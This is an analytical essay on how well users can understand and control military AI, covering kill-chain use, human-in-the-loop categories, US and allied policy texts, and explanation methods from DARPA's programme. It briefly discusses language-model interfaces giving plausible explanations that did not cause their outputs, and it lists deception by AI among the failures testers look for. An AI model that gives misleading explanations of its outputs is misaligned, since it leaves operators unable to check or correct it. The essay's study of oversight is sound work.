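# Understanding and controlling military AI: two design goals and their conflict with operational speed

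## What military AI does and what official policy asks of it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, rank targets, plan operations and steer drones. In some weapons, the software also selects what to strike. Governments that buy such systems ask for intelligibility and manageability, though their wording varies. Intelligibility is the degree to which a trained user can tell what a system is doing, why, and when it is likely to be wrong. Manageability is the degree to which a user can set a system's limits, redirect it, interrupt it and correct it in time to affect the outcome.

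Governments also want military AI because it is fast, but understanding and controlling it take time. An officer who asks why a program marked a building, then checks the answer against a second source, uses up minutes the program had saved. The seriousness of this conflict depends on what the machine does and what a person still decides, and both vary considerably between stages of an operation.

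### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. An imaginary brigade, for example, might follow these steps to destroy a formation of enemy tanks.

At the "find" step, a reconnaissance drone films a wooded area, and image-recognition software marks several shapes as probable armoured vehicles. Other software combines the footage with radar and intercepted radio traffic to locate each vehicle (fix), then follows the vehicles as they move (track). At the "target" step, a planning program compares the vehicles with the other targets on the brigade's list, proposes a priority and a weapon, and shows what is nearby. An officer studies the proposal and the commander authorises the strike. Attack drones fly out, and their onboard software may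 keep them on course after the radio link drops, recognise the vehicles and home in on them (engage). Afterwards, another program compares images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage (assess).

So AI can be used at every step, and most of those steps come before any weapon has moved. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. In June 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that US forces had mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The article does not trace the error to an AI system. Still, a program that ranks targets inherits any errors in the records it uses, and an officer who sees only the ranking cannot notice them.

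### In, on and out of the loop

In the tank example, the software that finds, ranks and proposes is a decision-support system, which means it recommends targets or plans and leaves the action to a person. General-purpose language models now do some of this work. According to NOTUS, systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops pick out likely targets from large amounts of data, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran.

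The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system during a mission, not the commander who authorises its use. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

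Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe these weapons by where the human stands in relation to a decision loop. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does not attack until a person has chosen the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis from a forum on law and security policy, matches the first roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

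Some weapons fit these categories better than others. By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own. It was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition, so the capability is older than much of the debate about it. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets even when jamming cuts its radio link. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, fall between the categories. Operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could correct their flight after losing the signal, prioritise targets using onboard vision and detonate without a further command.

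The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, and by some measures the drone could run a whole mission unaided. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call on each engagement. Just Security reasonably concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because of what it can do and partly because someone has chosen to let it. A commander can therefore change the same hardware's category by issuing a new order.

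A strike can also become harder to classify as the mission unfolds. The Pentagon gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so the brigade's strike appears to be semi-autonomous. But suppose, as Just Security does, that the brigade launches the drones twenty minutes after reconnaissance spotted the formation, and that the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A human was in the loop, but that person decided to strike a formation that has since broken up, and it is unclear how the commander would be held responsible if the drones' attacks then violated the law of war.

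### Where the two goals come from

The loop terms describe a person's position in the loop, but not what that person understands or could still change. Those questions belong to a different line of thinking, about the design of the machine and its interface.

Its best-known formula comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. In 2016 DARPA announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, and research teams started work in 2017. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and even their builders may struggle to say how a system reached a given output. To address this, DARPA wanted methods that would let human users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners.

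The order of the verbs implies a hypothesis that users who understand a system should trust it to the right degree, and that this should help them manage it better. Either link could fail, so the formula is better read as a research question than as a finding. A user might understand an explanation perfectly and trust the system too much because of it, or might know that the system has gone wrong but be unable to stop it.

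Before DARPA's programme, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, already required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, as well as clear procedures for switching functions on and off. DARPA's contribution was to put understanding, trust and control into one sentence and apply them to machine learning.

### The official texts side by side

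In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new version incorporates five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted for all the department's AI in February 2020. Two of them, "traceable" and "governable", correspond closely to intelligibility and manageability.

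NATO followed in 2021 with shared principles of responsible use. The British Ministry of Defence published a policy statement in 2022 and later issued Joint Service Publication 936, an internal rulebook for putting the statement into practice. At the United Nations, states have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particular types of arms. The most recent US text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. President Trump signed it in June 2026.

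| Text | Status | On understanding | On control | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Superseded | Interface "readily understandable to trained operators", with "traceable feedback on system status" | "Clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Part of the 2023 directive | Traceable: "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" | Governable: "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | What is "appropriate", and who is "relevant" |
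| NATO principles (2021) | Shared policy of the allies | A principle on explainability and traceability | A principle on governability | The degree of each |
| UK statement (2022) and JSP 936 | Ministry policy | The people concerned must understand systems and their outputs | Human control by defined means | The level, which depends on context |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest published version | As in 2012, plus technologies and data "explainable by relevant personnel" | As in 2012, plus limits on the area of an engagement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
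| White House, NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | No separate requirement for systems | "Steerable, and controllable" | How much control, and how fast |
| CCW talks | Two-year mandate from November 2026 | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Content and legal form |

Most of these texts require both qualities, and their headings are similar, but they differ in who is expected to understand the system. The 2012 directive focuses on the operator, who should be able to see the system's status and know how to work it. An interface could meet that modest standard without showing why the software mistook a farm vehicle for a tank. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive went further and required technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this wording, the personnel must be able to do the explaining, but the directive's policy section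 does not specify which personnel are relevant. An engineer in a test office might therefore satisfy the clause even if the operator could not explain anything.

Another paragraph of the directive comes closer to full intelligibility. It requires the armed services to establish and review training so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including an adversary's possible countermeasures. Knowing the limitations helps a person judge when the system is likely to be wrong. But training happens before the mission, so an operator cannot learn from it that a particular recommendation on the screen is bad.

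The US texts are more concrete about control. The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and an area that match the intentions of commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time. It also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, not go on to choose targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Engineers can test these requirements. However, the policy sections give no figure for how quickly an operator must be able to stop a weapon, even though a stop command has no effect after impact.

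US policy centres on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which deliberately has no agreed definition. In 2016, as Just Security recounts, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That argument has some merit, because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to act, while a staff planning a strike on a depot may have days. A single rule would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the staff. The department also backs the phrase with a review process, in which three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than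 people.

However, procedure determines only who decides, not what they should decide. Outside critics, and operators who think they have too little time for judgment, have no standard for showing that a given arrangement is inadequate. A defence bill before the US Senate in June 2026 would have put this problem into law. It would have barred the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS noted that the text did not describe what that judgment would look like.

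Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's policy section does not require this. It sets out how a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own can be approved, and it exempts some on-the-loop defences from that approval process. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct official statement that it has not.

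The directive fits decision-support software worst of all, because the Department of Defense excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" from the directive's scope. In the tank example, the attack drones therefore fall under the directive, but the program that put the formation at the top of the brigade's list probably does not. The directive requires the drone's maker to provide an understandable interface, feedback on status and an off switch. The program's maker answers to the 2020 principles, which cover all the department's AI but in far more general terms. This is awkward because the person who approves a list badly needs to know where its entries came from.

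*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it would be hard to decide where that system ends, since nearly every database and sensor an army owns feeds the kill chain at some point. A more cautious proposal, in Just Security, is for the Pentagon to clarify where its existing categories place software that plans and executes several steps and advises commanders along the way.

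### Rules still in the making

Two of the texts may soon change. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, and that a binding protocol remains possible. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

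The convention works by consensus among its 128 states parties, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, counts about 100 countries in favour of binding rules and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the proposed approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons yet requires people to understand or control them, although the general law of war still applies to every strike.

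The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and those that are unpredictable. The second prohibition would amount to a minimum standard of intelligibility, because a weapon is predictable only if someone can foresee what it will do.

US policy has shifted its emphasis towards control. NSPM-11 requires all AI in the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system maintains its performance when conditions vary, even beyond those intended. Steerability is the ability to shape how a system behaves internally so that it pursues its assigned objectives. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take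 corrective action".

None of the four means that a user can find out why a system produced an output. Monitoring shows an operator what is happening, which is part of intelligibility. The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach personnel about the capabilities and limitations of current AI, but general knowledge of AI doesn't explain a particular recommendation. Steerability is also of limited help to an operator, because whoever trains or configures a model shapes its internal behaviour, usually long before a mission, and a soldier in the field can do little to change it. Controllability is closer to manageability, but its definition includes no time limit.

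The control that official policy requires includes control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Four months earlier, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over, among other things, the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* identifies the main change from the Biden years as moving testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract. A government can have full control over its suppliers even when the operator using the system has very little control over it.

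NSPM-11 also gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, until early September 2026. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the one to cite. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy section, which neither removes nor protects the existing requirement that relevant personnel be able to explain a weapon's technologies and data. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He also said Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more concerned. He had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what considerations were shaping the update, and had received no answer when the article appeared.

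## What it means for an operator to understand a system

Official policy requires people to understand military AI but mostly leaves open who must understand what. A soldier may be able to work every control on a targeting console without knowing why the software marked one truck and ignored the next. The engineer who wrote the software may know how it processes an image but not know what trucks normally do on that road.

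A system is intelligible to the extent that a trained user can understand it, so intelligibility depends on the user as well as the machine. It can change within a single mission as the weather changes or the enemy tries something new. In practice, users most need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, so that they can stop relying on its output in time.

### Intelligibility and its neighbours

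Writers on military AI use at least five other words for related qualities, and they use them inconsistently. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, summarised a discussion in which some panellists attributed this inconsistency to professional habits. Technical specialists narrow a term until they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave it open to interpretation. The qualities are still distinct, and a system can have one without the others.

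Transparency concerns how much information about a system is open to inspection. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, counts outsiders' access to this information, ideally through an audit, as part of transparency. Its example is the software Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza. Israel has released little about how the software works, but Israeli intelligence officers might still understand it well, so a system can be intelligible to its users and closed to everyone else.

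A system is interpretable if a person can follow its working directly. A close-in weapon, the rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against missiles, classifies an object as a threat mainly by its speed and heading, and a sailor could check that rule by hand. Most image recognition relies on large neural networks, which nobody can check by hand because they combine millions of numbers learned from data.

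Explainability means that the system, or a second program attached to it, can give reasons that a person can understand. An image-recognition program might highlight the turret and gun barrel when it labels a vehicle as a tank. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for US defence and intelligence, cautions that an explanation "might not fully describe how the AI arrived at its recommendation".

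Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards which data, software and people produced an outcome. A log might show that a target list entry was based on a three-year-old satellite image and that a captain approved the strike at 04:12. Predictability means being able to foresee what the system will do. A crew launching an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, can foresee that it will fly towards a transmitting radar.

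An operator might not know that an image-recognition program fails in snow, even if its code is published, it highlights the turrets in an image, and it keeps a perfect log. Whether operators can know this also depends on who they are. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call a system opaque in practice if a particular user lacks the skill or time to follow it, and opaque in principle if nobody can follow it, including its developers. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both.

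It makes little sense, then, to ask whether military AI in general is intelligible. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) urge researchers and policymakers to name the particular system and its use instead. For example, a test can settle whether a trained drone crew can tell when a given recognition program is likely to fail.

### Who needs to understand what

*The UK's AI Principles*, a set of discussion cards on British policy, leaves open how deeply a developer, an operator, a commander or a policymaker needs to understand a system. The depth each person needs depends largely on what they have to decide.

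During a mission, an operator has to accept, check or reject one output, perhaps within seconds. A short reason for that output can help, and so can a sign that the system's input is unlike its training data. A general explanation of how neural networks work can't help at that moment, and even a correct explanation of the output may be too complicated to use.

To decide whether to use the system, and where, for how long and against what, the commander must know its typical mistakes and how severe they are. Wood and Rebera expect senior commanders to decide based on a generic understanding of the system, while leaders of small units also consider which of their people know it best. A superior who doubts a subordinate's judgment should take the decision away from them.

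William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume a weapon issued by their state is lawful, within the limits set out in its legal review and its instructions for use. Commanders can rely on this earlier work only if they can apply those limits. They can act on a warning that a weapon is unreliable under dense trees, but not on an average accuracy score.

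The tester needs the deepest understanding. According to Boothby, testers must reproduce the data and tasks of the intended use and have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, from hacking and corrupted software to bias and deception by the AI. Nobody can know that such a list is complete, but a tester who can see how a system reaches its outputs is more likely to guess what belongs on it. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood likewise finds explanations most valuable to designers and troubleshooters.

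An investigator has more time than any of them but depends on records, including a record of what the operator saw on the screen. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Wood argues that engineers could have made the ship's Aegis combat system explainable, but that this would not have addressed the causes, which he identifies as overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units. An investigator could therefore understand the machine completely and still need to find out what the crew had understood.

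### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory developed a model of what an operator's display should show, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and an agent here is software that plans and acts with some independence. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* divides what the agent should show into three levels: its current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes.

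For example, a program might route a reconnaissance drone to a wood where enemy tanks may be hiding. At Level 1, the operator's display shows the drone's position, its goal of reaching the wood by 14:10, and its planned route north of a ridge. At Level 2, the display adds that the program chose this route because of a reported enemy radar to the south, and that the drone must avoid a village and keep enough fuel to return. At Level 3, it gives an expected arrival between 14:08 and 14:15 and an 85 per cent chance of keeping the radio link, and warns that the radar report is five hours old.

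An operator who sees only Level 1 might notice that the route is oddly long but could not tell a sensible detour from a fault. The reasons at Level 2 let the operator correct a false assumption, for instance if artillery destroyed the radar an hour ago. The estimates at Level 3 show which parts of the plan are uncertain before the drone reaches them.

The levels match the definition of intelligibility fairly closely, which covers what the system is doing, why, and when it is likely to be wrong. However, the model describes what a display should contain, and an operator under pressure may not take it all in. The transparency studies reviewed by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, therefore measure response time and workload as well as performance.

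Level 2 is also technically difficult to achieve when a neural network chooses a route, because another program may have to reconstruct the reasons and may get them wrong. A conventional route planner adds up explicit penalties for distance, fuel and danger, so its display can show the actual reasons for its choice.

### Hard cases

A system can be intelligible to its operator without explaining its behaviour. A pilot who has trained with a heat-seeking missile knows that it steers towards a hot source and that a flare can lure it away, so the pilot can tell what the missile is doing, why, and when it is likely to miss. Wood makes a similar point about older autonomous weapons, many of which contain no AI. If combatants can reliably predict how such a weapon will function where they plan to use it, that may be enough for responsible use.

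Military working dogs are a harder case, because no simple rule governs what they do. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who deploy opaque AI should see themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler cannot look into a dog's mind but may predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about dogs. In the 2024 paper, Wood describes six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy. One of them means that food is nearby and Buddy should go on the leash at once. He thinks a written guide would not help a stranger much, because that kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, and a stranger has nothing to compare it with.

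By the definition, Buddy is highly intelligible to his owner and barely intelligible to anyone else. The comparison shows that understanding can come from practice as well as from explanations. It fits software less well, because dogs give constant cues through posture, pace and sound, whereas an image-recognition program may produce only a label and a confidence score. Dogs also change little from week to week. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, and an operator's feel for the old version could then be misleading about the new one. Wood concedes that familiarity does not directly produce good predictions and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He offers no measurements of how well operators develop a feel for AI, so the handler model still needs testing.

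The opposite problem arises when a system gives a fluent reason that did not cause its output. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program examined a picture of a dog. One heat map marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another marked the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps were very similar. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

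Language models can also give plausible explanations that don't reflect how a system reached its output. According to Wood and colleagues, the US company Palantir says users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask for clarification of the output in plain English. Suppose an officer asks such an interface why a warehouse ranks third on a target list, and it answers that lorries visited the warehouse at night. This may be true even though the ranking came from an outdated label in a database. The answer gives the officer a reason to trust the ranking rather than check it, so it makes the system less intelligible even if the officer feels better informed. MetaConstellation also combines separate models for images, text and other data, and Boothby asks whether anyone could explain their combined output even if each model came with its own explanation.

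Other systems are easier to understand in training than in the field. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel (2020) imagines an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, its crew cannot know exactly what it will do, because they cannot know what it will meet underground. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and that the crew only needs to predict what the drone will do if it meets a given obstacle.

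That correction is fair, but it requires the crew to know which obstacles the drone can handle. As Wood accepts, developers cannot train a system on every object from every angle in all weather. A crew still understands the drone in the most important respect if it recognises an unfamiliar situation and doubts the drone accordingly, but it loses that understanding if it fails to notice, even though the drone may not have changed.

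### Why understanding may be a condition for using force

Holland Michel describes a common ideal that AI should do what people expect, and that "it must do so for intelligible reasons". The second requirement needs an argument, because a weapon that always did what people expected might seem good enough.

1. A person who uses force must aim it only at lawful targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected, and must treat people as civilians in case of doubt.
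2. To meet those duties through a system, the person must judge what it will do in this particular attack or, with decision-support software, whether its recommendation is sound.
3. Nobody can make that judgment about a system they do not understand.
4. It is irresponsible to use force without being able to make that judgment, even if things turn out well.

It follows that nobody can responsibly use force through a system they do not understand.

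The first premise summarises existing law. The fourth is hard to deny, because a driver who closes his eyes on the motorway is reckless even if he gets home safely. Commanders can rely on the experts who approved a weapon to judge whether it is lawful in general, which might seem to weaken the second premise. But those experts cannot judge in advance whether there is a family in the farmhouse beside a particular target.

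Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which is ambiguous. On a strict reading, people understand a system only if they can reconstruct why it produced an output. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* takes roughly this view and concludes that without such understanding, commanders cannot exercise the "reasonable judgment" that the law of war requires. This standard seems too strict, because it would also rule out working dogs, whose handlers cannot reconstruct why they act as they do.

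Wood and Rebera ask for less. They hold that a commander who sets limits on where and how long a system may operate needs at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how bad they would be, and ought not to deploy it without that understanding. This version of the premise is more plausible. It allows the heat-seeking missile and the familiar dog but rules out an unfamiliar program known only by its good reputation. It does not solve the problem of accountability, however. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* treats opacity as a barrier both to predicting outcomes and to accountability for them, and a commander's sense of a system's limits may be of little use to an investigator who has to find out why it failed.

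### Is proven reliability enough?

Some philosophers think a good track record can replace an explanation. Alex John London has defended this kind of view for medicine, where doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium because evidence shows they work, without knowing exactly how. If an opaque diagnostic program is more accurate than one doctors can interpret, choosing the interpretable one could harm patients.

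Wood makes a military version of the argument. If an army tests an opaque system under many conditions and it always works as intended, each test it passes is another reason to call it reliable, whether or not anyone can see inside it. Wood adds that people are opaque too, and that soldiers trust one another even though they can't read each other's minds.

Boothby worries that a system may have reached the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasons may lead to disastrous answers later. He also thinks human mistakes differ from machine mistakes because people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, whereas with AI they may find out what went wrong too late or never. This is perhaps generous to humans, who can give confident but false accounts of their own decisions, though an inquiry can at least question them.

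War also differs from medicine in a way that weakens the argument from reliability. Tests establish reliability only for the conditions they cover, and an enemy has every reason to create other conditions. An illness does not study the clinical trial and then change its symptoms to defeat the drug. (Bacteria do evolve resistance, but not by design.)

Suppose a recognition program classifies 980 out of 1,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 98 per cent. Only 25 of the images show vehicles under camouflage netting, and the program gets 20 of those wrong. If the enemy then puts netting over all its vehicles, accuracy falls to 20 per cent, even though the software has not changed and the test result was correct. If the testers had included no netted vehicles, they would have had no accuracy figure for them.

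Explanations can suggest where to look for failures that no test has yet found. If an explanation correctly showed that the program depended on the outline of the hull, a tester would think to try netting, tarpaulins, branches and inflatable decoys. The tester would still have to run those tests, since the explanation might be wrong. Explanation and reliability are therefore less opposed than participants in the debate sometimes suggest.

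The operator's problem is different because the enemy may put up the netting after the tests are over. Boothby wants testers to check that a system will consistently notify its operator when it is not operating as designed, which would help with corrupted software or a broken sensor. But he notes that a system can perform as designed and still get the task wrong. A program that mistakes a decoy for a tank may be working normally, in which case no fault warning appears and someone has to notice that the scene looks odd.

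The reliability required also depends on the task. Wood is fairly relaxed about opaque software for dogfights between fighter aircraft, such as the AI pilots that outperformed humans in several respects in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, because he sees little risk of targeting mistakes. An enemy pilot could still search for manoeuvres that confuse the software, but the likely result would be a lost aircraft rather than a bombed apartment block. Boothby suggests that states set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses, with ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons and a high or very high score for other uses of force. The principle is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate such a score, and an operator needs to know the conditions in which the system fails, which a single number would hide.

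### Judgment with opaque systems

If some opaque systems are useful enough to keep, commanders need a way to decide when to use them. Wood and Rebera's default is not to deploy one. A commander should make an exception only if the system clearly improves matters and neither human subordinates nor a deterministic system, whose behaviour follows fixed rules, could do the job.

They treat judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and overload and recovers with rest. In their example, a commander faces an enemy that is massing aircraft, drones and ground units but has not yet attacked. She can handle the present threats herself, but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front or began sabotage behind her lines. She could let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset triggers are met, or run the whole targeting process, but only against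 incoming missiles and drones. Handing over a limited task saves her judgment for decisions that need it more.

A commander should keep the decisions that depend on details no designer foresaw. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an old example in the ethics of war. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant as a lawful target, but a person might hesitate to kill him if he is bathing or enjoying the sun. They argue that AI systems lack this kind of sensitivity because it cannot be written down as rules. That inference is questionable, since machine-learning systems also pick up patterns that nobody has written down. But their case for leaving such decisions to the commander does not depend on it, because she cannot tell which details an opaque system took into account.

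Treating judgment as a resource explains why control can sometimes improve when a person hands over part of the work, but it is less convincing as a rule for when to do so. Wood and Rebera say that anyone who has delegated to an opaque system should end the day with almost no judgment left, or else they delegated unnecessarily. Following this rule would leave the commander no reserve for a surprise attack in the evening. It would also encourage her to put off delegating until she is most tired and least able to assess the system or herself.

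They also advise a commander who knows little about a system to look for alternatives first or to learn more about it quickly. In a crisis there may be no time for either, so she would have to learn the system's limits beforehand and decide, while she is still rested, which tasks she would hand over and under what restrictions.

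## Methods of explanation and what experiments show

Commanders who must learn a system's limits before a crisis can learn some of them from training and test reports. They can also learn from explanations, which engineers can generate in several ways.

Suppose a drone photographs a vehicle beside a barn. An image classifier, which is a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels the vehicle "tank" with a score of 0.91 out of 1, but it is a crop sprayer with a long folded boom. The classifier learned from photographs in which tanks had usually churned up the ground, so it treats track marks in mud as strong evidence of a tank, and a tractor has left such marks beside the barn. The officer who has to accept or reject the label knows none of this, and a good explanation would draw the officer's attention to the marks in the mud.

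### Five ways to explain one label

DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded work on all five main methods. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe what its eleven technical teams were building.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small square of the image, run the classifier again, record how far the score falls, and repeat for every square. If covering the boom lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.84 and covering the mud lowers it to 0.35, the mud matters eight times as much (a fall of 0.56 against 0.07). A faster method uses calculus to estimate how sensitive the score is to each region. Raytheon BBN, a DARPA contractor, used a version of this faster method.

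The officer would see a bright patch over the mud and might become suspicious. But a heat map shows only which part of the image influenced the classifier, not which feature in that part it used. If the marks ran underneath the vehicle, the bright patch would cover the vehicle too, and the officer would probably assume that the classifier had recognised its shape.

Another method is to show similar past cases. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the training pictures whose lists are closest to the new picture's list. The officer might see five pictures of tanks, all standing in churned mud. If the officer notices the mud, it is a strong clue that the network is relying on the mud rather than the tanks.

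A team at Rutgers University instead chose the examples that would best teach a user how the model decides. It worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. Turek, the DARPA programme's manager, reports in a 2021 slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. They had learned how the program behaves, which is part of intelligibility, but that did not tell them whether it was right about a patient.

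A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different label. For a classifier f and a picture x, the program searches for the picture x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). Here it might report that the label would have been "agricultural vehicle" without the track marks. Charles River Analytics, another contractor, added and removed concepts that a person would recognise and recorded how the output changed, for example in a program that detects pedestrians.

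Counterfactuals are useful because the officer can act on them, in this case by checking whether the marks belong to the vehicle. However, many changes can flip a label. Removing the boom's shadow might flip it, and so might altering pixels too faintly for anyone to see. The officer sees only the change the program selected.

Some models are simple enough to read directly. One might give two points for a turret, two for a gun barrel, one for tracks and one for a length over six metres, and label anything with at least four points a "tank". If a crop sprayer's boom is counted as a barrel and the marks in the mud as tracks, a sprayer over six metres long scores four and is labelled a tank, but an officer can see which points were wrong. However, a neural network is usually needed to find the barrels and tracks in the image first, so the readable model depends on an opaque one.

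A team at Texas A&M University used a deep network to make predictions, trained a simple model to imitate it, and took the explanations from the simple model. If such a simple model matches the network on 95 out of 100 pictures, its explanations for the other five are of decisions that the network did not make.

Written explanations are the easiest kind to understand. Raytheon BBN matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels, so its system could produce sentences like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Those sentences had some connection to the network's activity. A modern language model could write a more fluent paragraph about the crop sprayer's long barrel and low profile without mentioning the mud.

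### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA gave its teams two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst searches a mass of video and images and decides which of the software's recommendations to pursue. In the other, an operator directs a simulated autonomous vehicle and decides how to use it on future missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the briefing for prospective teams, lists questions that users should be able to get answered, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

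The evaluation plan had four conditions. In three of them, people would use an explainable system with no explanations, partial explanations or full ones. In the fourth, a control group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. The control was necessary because making a system explainable can change how accurate it is. Researchers would measure users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system's behaviour in new situations, their performance on the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. Results on these measures can differ, since a user may like an explanation without making better decisions.

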